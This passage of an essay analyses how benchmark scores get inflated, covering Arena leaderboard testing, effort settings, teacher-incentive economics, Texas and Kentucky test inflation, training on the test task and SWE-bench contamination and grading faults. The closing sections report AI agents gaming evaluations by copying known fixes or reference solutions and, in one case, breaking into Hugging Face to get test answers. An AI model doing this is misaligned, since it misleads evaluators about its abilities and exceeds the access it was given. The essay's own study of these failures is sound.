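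The experiment is better evidence that the gain was narrow. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena material did not raise scores and may have lowered them slightly. This evidence is still limited, because a model can become much more useful in conversation without knowing more facts.

The Decoder reports that Arena's operators defended the practice, arguing that testing before release is good if it helps companies build models that millions of people prefer. That defense is incomplete because not everyone reads the ratings as a measure of popularity.

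### What Arena has changed

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that anyone could enter as many versions as its capacity allowed. It pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Singh and colleagues say they learned that companies were testing several versions at once only after contacting Arena about something else in November 2024. A policy open to everyone can still mostly benefit the companies that know about it and have several versions to test.

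Arena has since changed several rules. It first proposed to mark a score as provisional only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it adopted a broader rule in September 2025. Any model that Arena tested anonymously before release now has a "preliminary" score until enough fresh votes come in.

As of late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires a company that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule addresses what happened with Maverick. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from voting.

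Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions, and by limiting how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has adopted neither measure. Its October 2026 rules still let companies test multiple versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating has settled. Arena also still gives companies the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. The new rules therefore mostly address luck, which fresh votes would have reduced anyway, and companies can still choose whichever version voters like best.

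Arena now shows more of the uncertainty by giving a range beside each model's rank, calculated from the margins of error. The best rank in the range is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible rating is above this model's highest. The range accounts for chance in the votes on one version, but it does not widen if the company tried 26 other versions first.

### The same model under different conditions

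A company can also choose among results from a single version of a model, because the score depends on the instructions the model receives, the tools available to it, the number of attempts it gets and how much computation it can use before answering.

In 2026 a model's name often no longer identifies what was tested, because the same model can be run at different "effort" settings, which roughly control how much computation it may spend on reasoning. Arena's changelog for July lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 separately at "high" and "max" effort. In March Arena added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its coding leaderboard at both medium and high effort inside Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as a programming agent. Recent additions to the main text leaderboard include GPT-6 Astra at "max", Claude Sonnet 5.5 at "xhigh" and Gemini 4 Argon at "high". Each company defines its own settings, so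 two models with the same effort label may use very different amounts of computation.

A developer drawing up a results table has to choose which effort setting to report for each model. It can compare its own model at maximum effort with a rival at a middle setting, and every number in the table will be accurate. Reporting the cost next to each score would make this mismatch easier to spot.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any one try, and gets five independent tries with only one success needed, it will solve 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, of the tasks. But a model that always solves the same 40% of tasks and never the others will still score 40% with five tries. A reader can't convert a five-try score into a one-try score without knowing which kind of model it is. The five-try score is useful if the answers can easily be checked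 automatically, as when code must pass a set of tests, but much less useful if the user has to find the right answer among five.

A model's instructions can differ too. The April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a company choose the standing instructions its public model received during testing. The October version no longer contains that provision.

A small detail in how answers are marked can change a comparison between models. When Llama 4 came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points on its index of seven tests and gave Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, 36. The firm's marking program rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Once the firm accepted that wording, The Decoder reports, Scout rose to 43 and Maverick to 50. The gap shrank from 13 points to 7, so almost half of it had come from the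 way Scout phrased its answers.

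## How effort moves from the ability to the test

A company that publishes only its best result inflates a score after the work is finished. Rewarding high scores can also change the work itself, because anyone who gains from a higher score has a reason to spend time on whatever raises it fastest. The score can then rise much faster than the ability it is meant to measure, even if nobody gets lucky, hides a result or breaks a rule.

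### Paying for one task out of two

The standard account of this problem is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). It starts from an American dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters said that teachers would work harder. Opponents said that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, so a fixed wage would be better.

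In the model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and thinking skills, which nothing measures. One more unit of effort is worth B₁ to the school if it goes into basic skills and B₂ if it goes into thinking skills. The school pays a bonus for basic skills, and each extra unit of effort that the bonus attracts draws s units away from thinking skills. If the test measures basic skills perfectly, the best bonus per unit is

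bonus = B₁ − s × B₂.

If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.5 and s is 0.8, the formula gives 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. A negative bonus would pay the teacher for bad results, which she could produce without any effort. The school should therefore pay no bonus, even though basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. If s were only 0.2, the best bonus would be 0.7. If teaching one kind of skill made it easier to teach the other, s would be negative and the bonus should be higher than B₁.

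Even the smallest bonus can do harm. Suppose the teacher doesn't mind how she divides her attention between basic skills and thinking skills. On a fixed wage, she will divide it as the school asks, but any bonus for basic skills will lead her to give them all of it. The fixed wage is therefore better if thinking skills are essential. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That seems plausible for many teachers, but a fixed wage would achieve little with someone who does nothing unless offered a bonus.

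Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a large bonus, while a colleague teaches thinking skills for a fixed wage.

### Ten hours of preparation

Effort can also shift between two ways of preparing for a single test. Suppose a pupil has ten hours before an examination. An hour of drill on old questions adds 3 points to her score and 0.5 to her ability in the subject. An hour of broad study adds 1.5 points to her score and 1 to her ability.

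| Preparation | Gain in score | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of drill | 30 | 5 |
| Five hours of each | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten hours of study | 15 | 10 |

Each hour a student moves from study to drill raises her score by 1.5 points and lowers her ability by 0.5. If only the score earns a reward, she will drill for all ten hours, which gives her the highest score and the least ability.

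Judging by the pupils who study, each unit of ability adds 1.5 points, so her 5 units account for 7.5 of her 30 points. The other 22.5 are score inflation from familiarity with this particular examination. A university that assumed she had studied would credit her with 20 units of ability. On a different examination in the same subject, where that familiarity did not help, she would gain 7.5 points, while a pupil who had studied would gain 15.

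The reward may still help if it makes people work more. A pupil who would otherwise have studied for only four hours ends up with slightly more ability after ten hours of drill. But a pupil who would have studied for ten hours anyway needs twenty hours of drill to gain as much ability. Rewarding scores is therefore most likely to help where people were doing little work before.

### Score gains in Texas and Kentucky

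*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) lists reallocation, coaching and score inflation among the common side effects of judging American schools by test results. Reallocation means moving lesson time towards the material the test covers. Coaching means practising features of the test itself, such as the wording of its questions.

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argue in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* that the usual evidence for a test's validity is a poor guide to how much of a gain in scores is real. Scores on a test may agree well with scores on other tests until people have a reason to drill for it. Researchers therefore check whether the gain also appears on a second test that nobody drills for. In the United States, the second test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests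 a sample of pupils in each state and has little effect on any teacher's career.

In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on NAEP, a national test. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic fourth-graders gained up to 0.49 on the state test, but students of colour as a group gained only 0.15 on NAEP. For comparison, a Tennessee experiment with small classes raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25.

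Reading scores on NAEP were also rising in the rest of the country, so little of the Texas gain was specific to Texas. Texas's fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, but the gains on the state test over an overlapping period were even larger.

The gap between black and white pupils also shrank substantially on the state test, but it widened slightly on NAEP. By 1998, the gap on the state test was about half the gap on NAEP.

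Klein and colleagues thought narrow preparation was a plausible cause, but they did not establish that it was the cause. Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's questions had similar wording, graphics and content. Some schools hired outside contractors to help raise their scores.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* fairly replies that pupils will improve more on a test matched to their state's curriculum than on a generic one. If Texas wants teachers to spend more time on fractions and they do, better results on fractions are the intended outcome. But people took the scores to mean that Texas children had become much better readers in general, and that improvement should also show up on tests written by someone else.

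The curriculum is also a less convincing explanation for what happened in 20 Texas schools in 1997. A few weeks after the state test, Klein and colleagues gave about 2,000 fifth-graders another mathematics test and two science tests. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on the other one, with a correlation of 0.46. But the schools' average scores on those two tests had a correlation of only 0.02, while their averages on the three tests that Klein and colleagues gave had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another.

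We would expect this if some schools drilled much more than others. Pupils in the same school get the same drill, so the abler ones still do better on both tests. But a school's average on the state test depends on how much it drilled as well as on how able its pupils are. However, with only 20 schools, all from one part of Texas, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily come out near zero, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions.

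Kentucky introduced the KIRIS test in 1992 as the basis for monitoring its schools and had replaced it by 1998, according to Education Week (2001). RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Koretz and Barron, examined whether the large gains on KIRIS were real, and Klein and colleagues cite it among the studies that found score inflation. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky's teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

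Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP, the national test, rose between 1994 and 1998, and critics wondered whether the state had excluded more weak pupils. A researcher checked this by looking at how similar pupils had done on the state's own test, and the gain remained statistically significant, as Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*.

The typical discrepancy is smaller than the one in Texas. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that between 2009 and 2024, state test scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Earlier studies had put the figure at 0.08, and in Texas fourth-grade reading it was between about 0.09 and 0.17. Some of the gap between state tests and NAEP may reflect real progress on material that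 NAEP does not cover. State tests remain useful despite the inflation. Because they cover nearly every pupil, a statistically adjusted state trend can sometimes estimate the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own small samples do.

### Training on the test task

AI developers also shift effort towards tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test's tasks to shape a model's training. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the text a model first learns from, or choose between collections of text by comparing the benchmark scores they lead to. This differs from leaking the answers because the model need not see any question from the test, just as a student can practise multiple-choice technique without seeing the examination paper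 in advance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct way to fit training data to benchmarks. The researchers rank a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and train a simple program to recognise the top 10%. They then run it over the whole collection and, by default, keep only the highest-scoring 10% of the text. Because the amount of training text is fixed, a document that resembles a test takes the place of one that doesn't.

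To find out how much such training matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models that had completed only this first stage. They split the models at November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. Newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8k, the arithmetic test, than older models trained with the same amount of computation.

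They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8k about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

The researchers also created the gap artificially by giving older models the extra training. These models outscored copies without it by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. The advantage disappeared when both groups then received further training on the same material.

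Leaked answers are unlikely to explain these results, because changing the format of the questions produced or removed the gap. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are normally scored by which of several possible answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had no clear advantage in that format. A large gap appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, which lists the options and asks the model to pick one, and the gap on MMLU disappeared when they tested it without listing the options. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more, much like students coached for a test.

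Giving the models equal training also changed their rankings. The average model moved 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8k, and one moved 21. Newer models' apparent improvement in scores for the same amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its original size. These figures come from fairly small models from 2024 and earlier, so they are not estimates for today's leading models.

### Giving every model the same preparation

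Hardt and his colleagues compare their remedy of equal training to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to the common complaint that benchmarks of similar skills often rank the same models differently. They found that the rankings agreed better when every model received the same preparation for each benchmark, and they recommend making this preparation a default part of benchmarking.

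One practical problem is that the tester needs suitable training material for every test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version of the preparation that needs no such material. It uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. Before this preparation, the models' rankings on GSM8k and another mathematics test, MathQA, were quite different, and afterwards they were much closer. The rankings on GSM8k and its variant GSM-plus-mini agreed both before and after, which matters because a procedure that disrupted good rankings would be of little use.

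Better agreement between the tests suggests that unequal preparation had caused much of the disagreement, but it does not prove that the new ranking is right for every purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after the same training, three well-known model families scored about equally well for the computation spent on them. The tests may therefore agree partly because they now mostly reflect how much computation went into each model.

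A company that wants to use a model as it is should care more about the ordinary score, since it won't first train the model on 600,000 extra mathematics problems. The adjusted score is more useful to a company that plans to train the model further, or to a researcher who wants to know whether a new design is better. Measuring the adjusted score also requires training every model, which outsiders often can't do when the developer keeps the weights private.

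### When preparing for a test is learning

Defenders of testing can reply that if a test covers what people ought to know, preparing for it is simply learning. Officials often introduce tests for this reason. Ho and Polikoff note that one aim of making graduation depend on a test is to direct students' and teachers' effort.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) distinguish gaming, which raises only the score, from improvement, which also raises the underlying quality. They ask when a scoring rule can make people choose improvement.

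The pupil with ten hours can get 15 points from ten hours of study or from five hours of drill, so no prize that depends only on this score will make study the better choice. A larger prize just gives her a stronger reason to drill. Adding an essay can change this. If an hour of study earns 2 essay marks, an hour of drill earns none, and each mark counts for w points, then an hour of study is worth 1.5 + 2w points in total and an hour of drill is still worth 3. Study is the better choice when w exceeds 0.75.

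A linear scoring rule multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds up the weighted results. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan as showing that such a rule can lead rational people to put their effort into real improvement. But some part of the assessment has to respond better to improvement than to gaming, so an essay would not help if pupils could memorise one in advance.

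Repeated testing can also favour improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes an extension of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model in which improvements carry over to later rounds but gaming does not. In this extension, the evaluator can encourage a wider range of good behaviour. In the ten-hour example, an hour of study would then earn 1.5 points every year. An hour of drill would earn 3 points in the first year but only 0.75 in each later year, because only the ability it added would carry over. The totals would be equal after three years, and study would be ahead from the fourth.

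That advantage depends on the test changing enough to make old drill useless, which the Texas test apparently did not. (Keeping the questions secret can also encourage broader study.) The person who chooses the preparation must also benefit from the later results. A teacher who has a class for one year gets the full benefit of drill, while much of the benefit of broad study goes to next year's teacher.

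A pass mark also affects where effort goes, because people differ in how far they are from it. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), gaming takes little effort but may fail, while improvement takes more effort but is certain to work. People just below the pass mark choose gaming, because a small boost is likely to be enough. People further away choose improvement if they can manage the effort. If improvement is hard enough, everyone who tries at all chooses gaming. Moving the pass mark changes who chooses each option, but the overall pattern depends on how much effort each option takes and how well it works.

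Both kinds of effort seem to have contributed to the newer AI models' lead. Improving at picking from listed options is mostly gaming, since few users need that skill and the lead on MMLU vanished without it. The lead on GSM8k is harder to classify. Older models caught up after training on mathematics problems, which suggests that the newer models' advantage came from similar training, but a model that has learned from 600,000 problems may also be better at mathematics. The leading models of 2024 did about as well on new problems in the style of GSM8k as on the originals, but this does not show that they had improved at other kinds of mathematics.

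## Leaked answers and faulty grading

If a model's training text contained a test's answers, the model may have learned only those answers. AI researchers call this contamination, and it inflates a score even if the developer didn't intend it. A grader can also distort a score by rejecting good work or accepting bad work. SWE-bench, a programming test, has had both contamination and faulty grading. OpenAI has twice backed a version of the test and later withdrawn its support after checking the tasks.

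### How a bug report becomes a test

Users of open-source software report its faults on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Somebody then proposes a fix, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. A careful programmer also includes tests, which are short programs that fail while the fault is there and pass once it is gone.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from these records. They collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that altered the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

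In each task, the model receives the original issue report, which averages 195 words, and the whole project as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It must resolve the issue by changing the code, without seeing the tests. It gets credit only if its version passes the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with older tests that check that everything else still works. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

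Taking tasks from real projects is easy and realistic, but whoever wrote the tests was checking one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well. The original fix was also already on the internet, where AI developers collect training text.

### Why OpenAI made the Verified set

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. It suspected that some of the tasks were impossible, which would make models look less capable than they were. Such an underestimate is a serious mistake because it can hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a task based on a report that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The hidden test required a warning message in exact words, which the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion that the model never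 saw.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They found that 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject a valid solution and 38.3% had descriptions that were too vague. Altogether, 68.3% failed the check. OpenAI admitted that the removal rule was probably too strict, but it wanted to be confident in the remaining tasks. It chose 500 of them and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

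GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the developers had mainly removed impossible tasks, though a larger share of easy tasks could explain some of the overall increase. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably already seen some of the tasks.

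### The February 2026 audit

SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of new model announcements. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

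OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one test required a function with a particular name, although a programmer could fix the fault without it. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered all three faults that the original fix had dealt with.

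The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could solve any of those 82 from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, so the highest achievable score could be lower. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "flawed".

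A model can beat such a ceiling if it guesses the missing requirement or remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a new setting, with a specific name, that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

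### How researchers detect leaked answers

A correct answer to an impossible question is strong evidence of a leak, but few benchmarks contain questions known to be impossible. A more general method is to compare a model's results on old and new tasks, because it can't have memorised a fix written after its training text was collected. Jimenez and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that most models did about as well on tasks from before 2023 as on later ones. GPT-4 was the exception, but they tested it on only a quarter of the tasks. The models also solved so few tasks, old or new, that the comparison could easily have missed a modest leak.

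Researchers can also search the training text for passages that resemble the test. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and another set of short programming problems. They found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to the training text. Leaks are one explanation, but problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be more routine and therefore easier.

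OpenAI tested whether models would reproduce material they had memorized from SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, and let it question the model being tested for up to 15 turns. A third model judged how much specific information the tested model produced, and another checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. OpenAI staff then read the strongest cases. The three models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini produced details of both a task's description and its fix when given only the task's identification number.

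This is convincing evidence that all three models were trained on some of the material, but much weaker evidence that this inflated their scores. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, and a model may have memorized a fix it could have written anyway. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real-world programming. That seems right for the last few percentage points of improvement, which are about as large as the benchmark's known errors, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole rise from 33% to 81% to leaked answers and faulty grading.

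### The replacement and its audit

OpenAI stopped reporting the Verified score and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) had designed this benchmark to address both leaks and unfair grading. To discourage leaks, they took the 731 public tasks from projects whose licences make commercial developers wary of using the code. They also bought private code from start-ups for 276 more tasks and kept another 858 tasks secret. To make grading fairer, they added a list of requirements to each task and gave the names that the tests expected. The tasks were also longer, with original fixes averaging 107 lines of code.

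On the public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may have come from changes in how people ran the test, since Deng and colleagues list scores of up to 43.6% for models from 2025. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A program flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after five months, by Ganhotra's count.

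The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of the broken tasks, in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The best model's score of 80.3% is surprisingly high given these findings. The AI-assisted review classed 27.4% of tasks as broken, including 4.1% whose tests were too weak and 23.3% whose tests could reject a correct solution. If those 23.3% always did so, a perfect programmer would score 76.7%. The engineers' figures give a ceiling of about 75%. Either the model met some unstated requirements, by luck or good judgment, or it had access to the answers.

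OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders could not recalculate the scores using only the sound ones. Ganhotra complains about this and argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of such checks and a second score for the cleaner part of the benchmark. Developers already know about some of the problems, and he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both mentioned signs of memorisation in notes to their own published scores.

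### Why one score can err in both directions

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired the benchmark task by task, changing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Their repairs make it possible to see whether the benchmark's faults raised or lowered scores.

| Main fault | Tasks changed or removed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the task never states | 141 | Down |
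| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Down |
| Grading program or test computer set up badly | 247 | Down |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Up |
| Tests miss part of the work | 34 | Up |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The benchmark was less faulty than the total of 480 suggests. Of the 247 tasks in the third row, 223 needed only adjustments to the grading files, such as running the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection. The original files may have graded answers to many of those tasks correctly.

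Suppose a model writes a correct solution for a share q of the tasks. The grader wrongly rejects a share r of the correct solutions. On the tasks that the model can't solve, it still gets credit for a share w, through weak tests or leaked answers. Then

score = q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × w.

A model that can solve 80% of the tasks, with r = 0.2 and w = 0.1, scores 64% + 2% = 66%. A second model with the same r can solve only 60%, but it has seen more of the answers, which raises its w to 0.45. It scores 48% + 18% = 66%. The two models get the same score, which is 14 points too low for the first and 6 points too high for the second.

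Strict tests lower the scores of strong models most, because those models produce more correct solutions that can be wrongly rejected. Weak tests mostly help weak models. When a test is strict, a model that remembers the leaked original fix will use the function name the test requires and pass, while a better programmer that doesn't remember it would fail. The value of r then also differs between models, so no single correction will work for the whole leaderboard.

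A project's maintainers may still reject code that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR paid maintainers to review AI-written fixes for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, from three of its 12 projects. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that passed. Maintainers can reject a change for its style as well as for its faults, so a rejection does not always mean that the grader made a mistake.

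To check each repair, Dan and colleagues gave the revised instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the old version nor the original fix, and kept the revision only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. In all, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. Without internet access, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained after the review. A lack of programming ability can therefore explain few of the best models' remaining failures on the old version.

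The method for finding faulty tasks favours the models used in it. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and examined the failures, so a faulty task that these models failed was more likely to be repaired or removed than one they passed. The effect is probably small, because Kimi K3, which was not used in the search, still scored 97.5%. Scores near 100% leave almost no room to measure further progress. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

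### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Schools have had to deal with people who obtain credit directly, without teaching or coaching. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers. They used the answers that Chicago pupils in grades three to seven gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000.

They looked for two signs in each class. The first was an unusually large rise in scores followed by an unusually poor result the next year. Good teaching can also produce a large rise, but pupils who have learned something should keep most of the gain. The second was a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers to consecutive questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A teacher hurrying to fill in or correct a stack of answer sheets may well leave such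 a pattern.

Neither sign proves much alone, but the two together are hard to explain without cheating. Suppose each sign appears by chance, independently of the other, in 5% of honest classes. Then only two or three of 1,000 honest classes should show both. If 40 do, most of those classes probably have altered answers. Reasoning this way, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. The figure is a minimum because the method would miss a teacher who changed only a few answers. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, as Campbell would have predicted.

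In 2002, Chicago school officials helped check the method for detecting cheating by retesting about 120 classes under supervision. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a full grade level on average. Classes that had made large gains with ordinary answer patterns roughly kept those gains.

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside describes a sudden jump in its model's score on SWE-bench Pro that did not show up on other benchmarks. Its engineers found that the model had been getting hold of the reference solutions. They closed that route easily but then found others.

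### When AI agents get credit without doing the task

Poolside's model was working as an agent, meaning it could run commands and use other software during the test. An agent can find answers during the test, whereas a model working from memory can only use answers that leaked into its training text. The answers to SWE-bench tasks are public.

Looking up the answers is not obviously wrong. A programmer who finds an existing fix for a fault should normally use it. But a company that buys a programming agent mostly wants it to fix faults nobody has fixed yet, and a score earned by copying is weak evidence that it can.

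For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works on the programming tool Cursor, had a second AI model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without telling it which had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web.

The agent had passed 87.1% of the tasks and had copied the fix on about 55% of all tasks. If Jain had failed those runs, the score would have dropped to about 32%. He instead ran the test again after blocking the agent's access to the internet and the project's later history, and it scored 73.0%. The agent could evidently solve most of the tasks on which it had copied. Failing runs for copying is a reasonable penalty, but the resulting score is a poor estimate of ability.

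Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern. A leading model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after they blocked GitHub. They also describe a rival repair of SWE-bench Pro in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Some of these losses may have occurred because an agent without the internet also can't read ordinary documentation.

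Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it promotes its own private benchmark. But the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell the most, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, audited a set of runs and found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had looked up the answer in more than 12% of them, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Jain's result for Opus 4.6 suggests that looking up answers may have made little difference to that model's score.

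These unequal losses can change which model comes first. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of programming agents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. The new benchmark contains different tasks, so copying does not explain all of the change. Still, the errors affected some models more than others, and Hardt's defence of rankings depends on errors affecting all models about equally.

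Some benchmarks produce misleading scores far more often than others. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They counted a run only if they could show that the benchmark had exposed a shortcut and that the resulting score was misleading. On Frontier Science, a set of research questions, 67% of the successful runs met this standard, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied from it. Some other benchmarks had no such runs. Shao and colleagues calculated the rates for SWE-bench Verified (21.7%) and SWE-bench Pro (10.8%) from runs they had already picked out as suspicious, so these figures are not estimates for those benchmarks as a whole.

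Such audits also make mistakes. When Shao and colleagues compared their method with human judgments on 53 Frontier Science runs, the method detected 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two runs that had no copying. The true rate on that benchmark could therefore be higher than 67%. The researchers also found cases where the agent did nothing clever, such as an empty submission that received full marks because of a fault in the grader.

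Other evaluators have reported the same behaviour. According to NIST, the American standards institute, Scale AI caught models searching the web for benchmark answers, and the models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the test's solutions.

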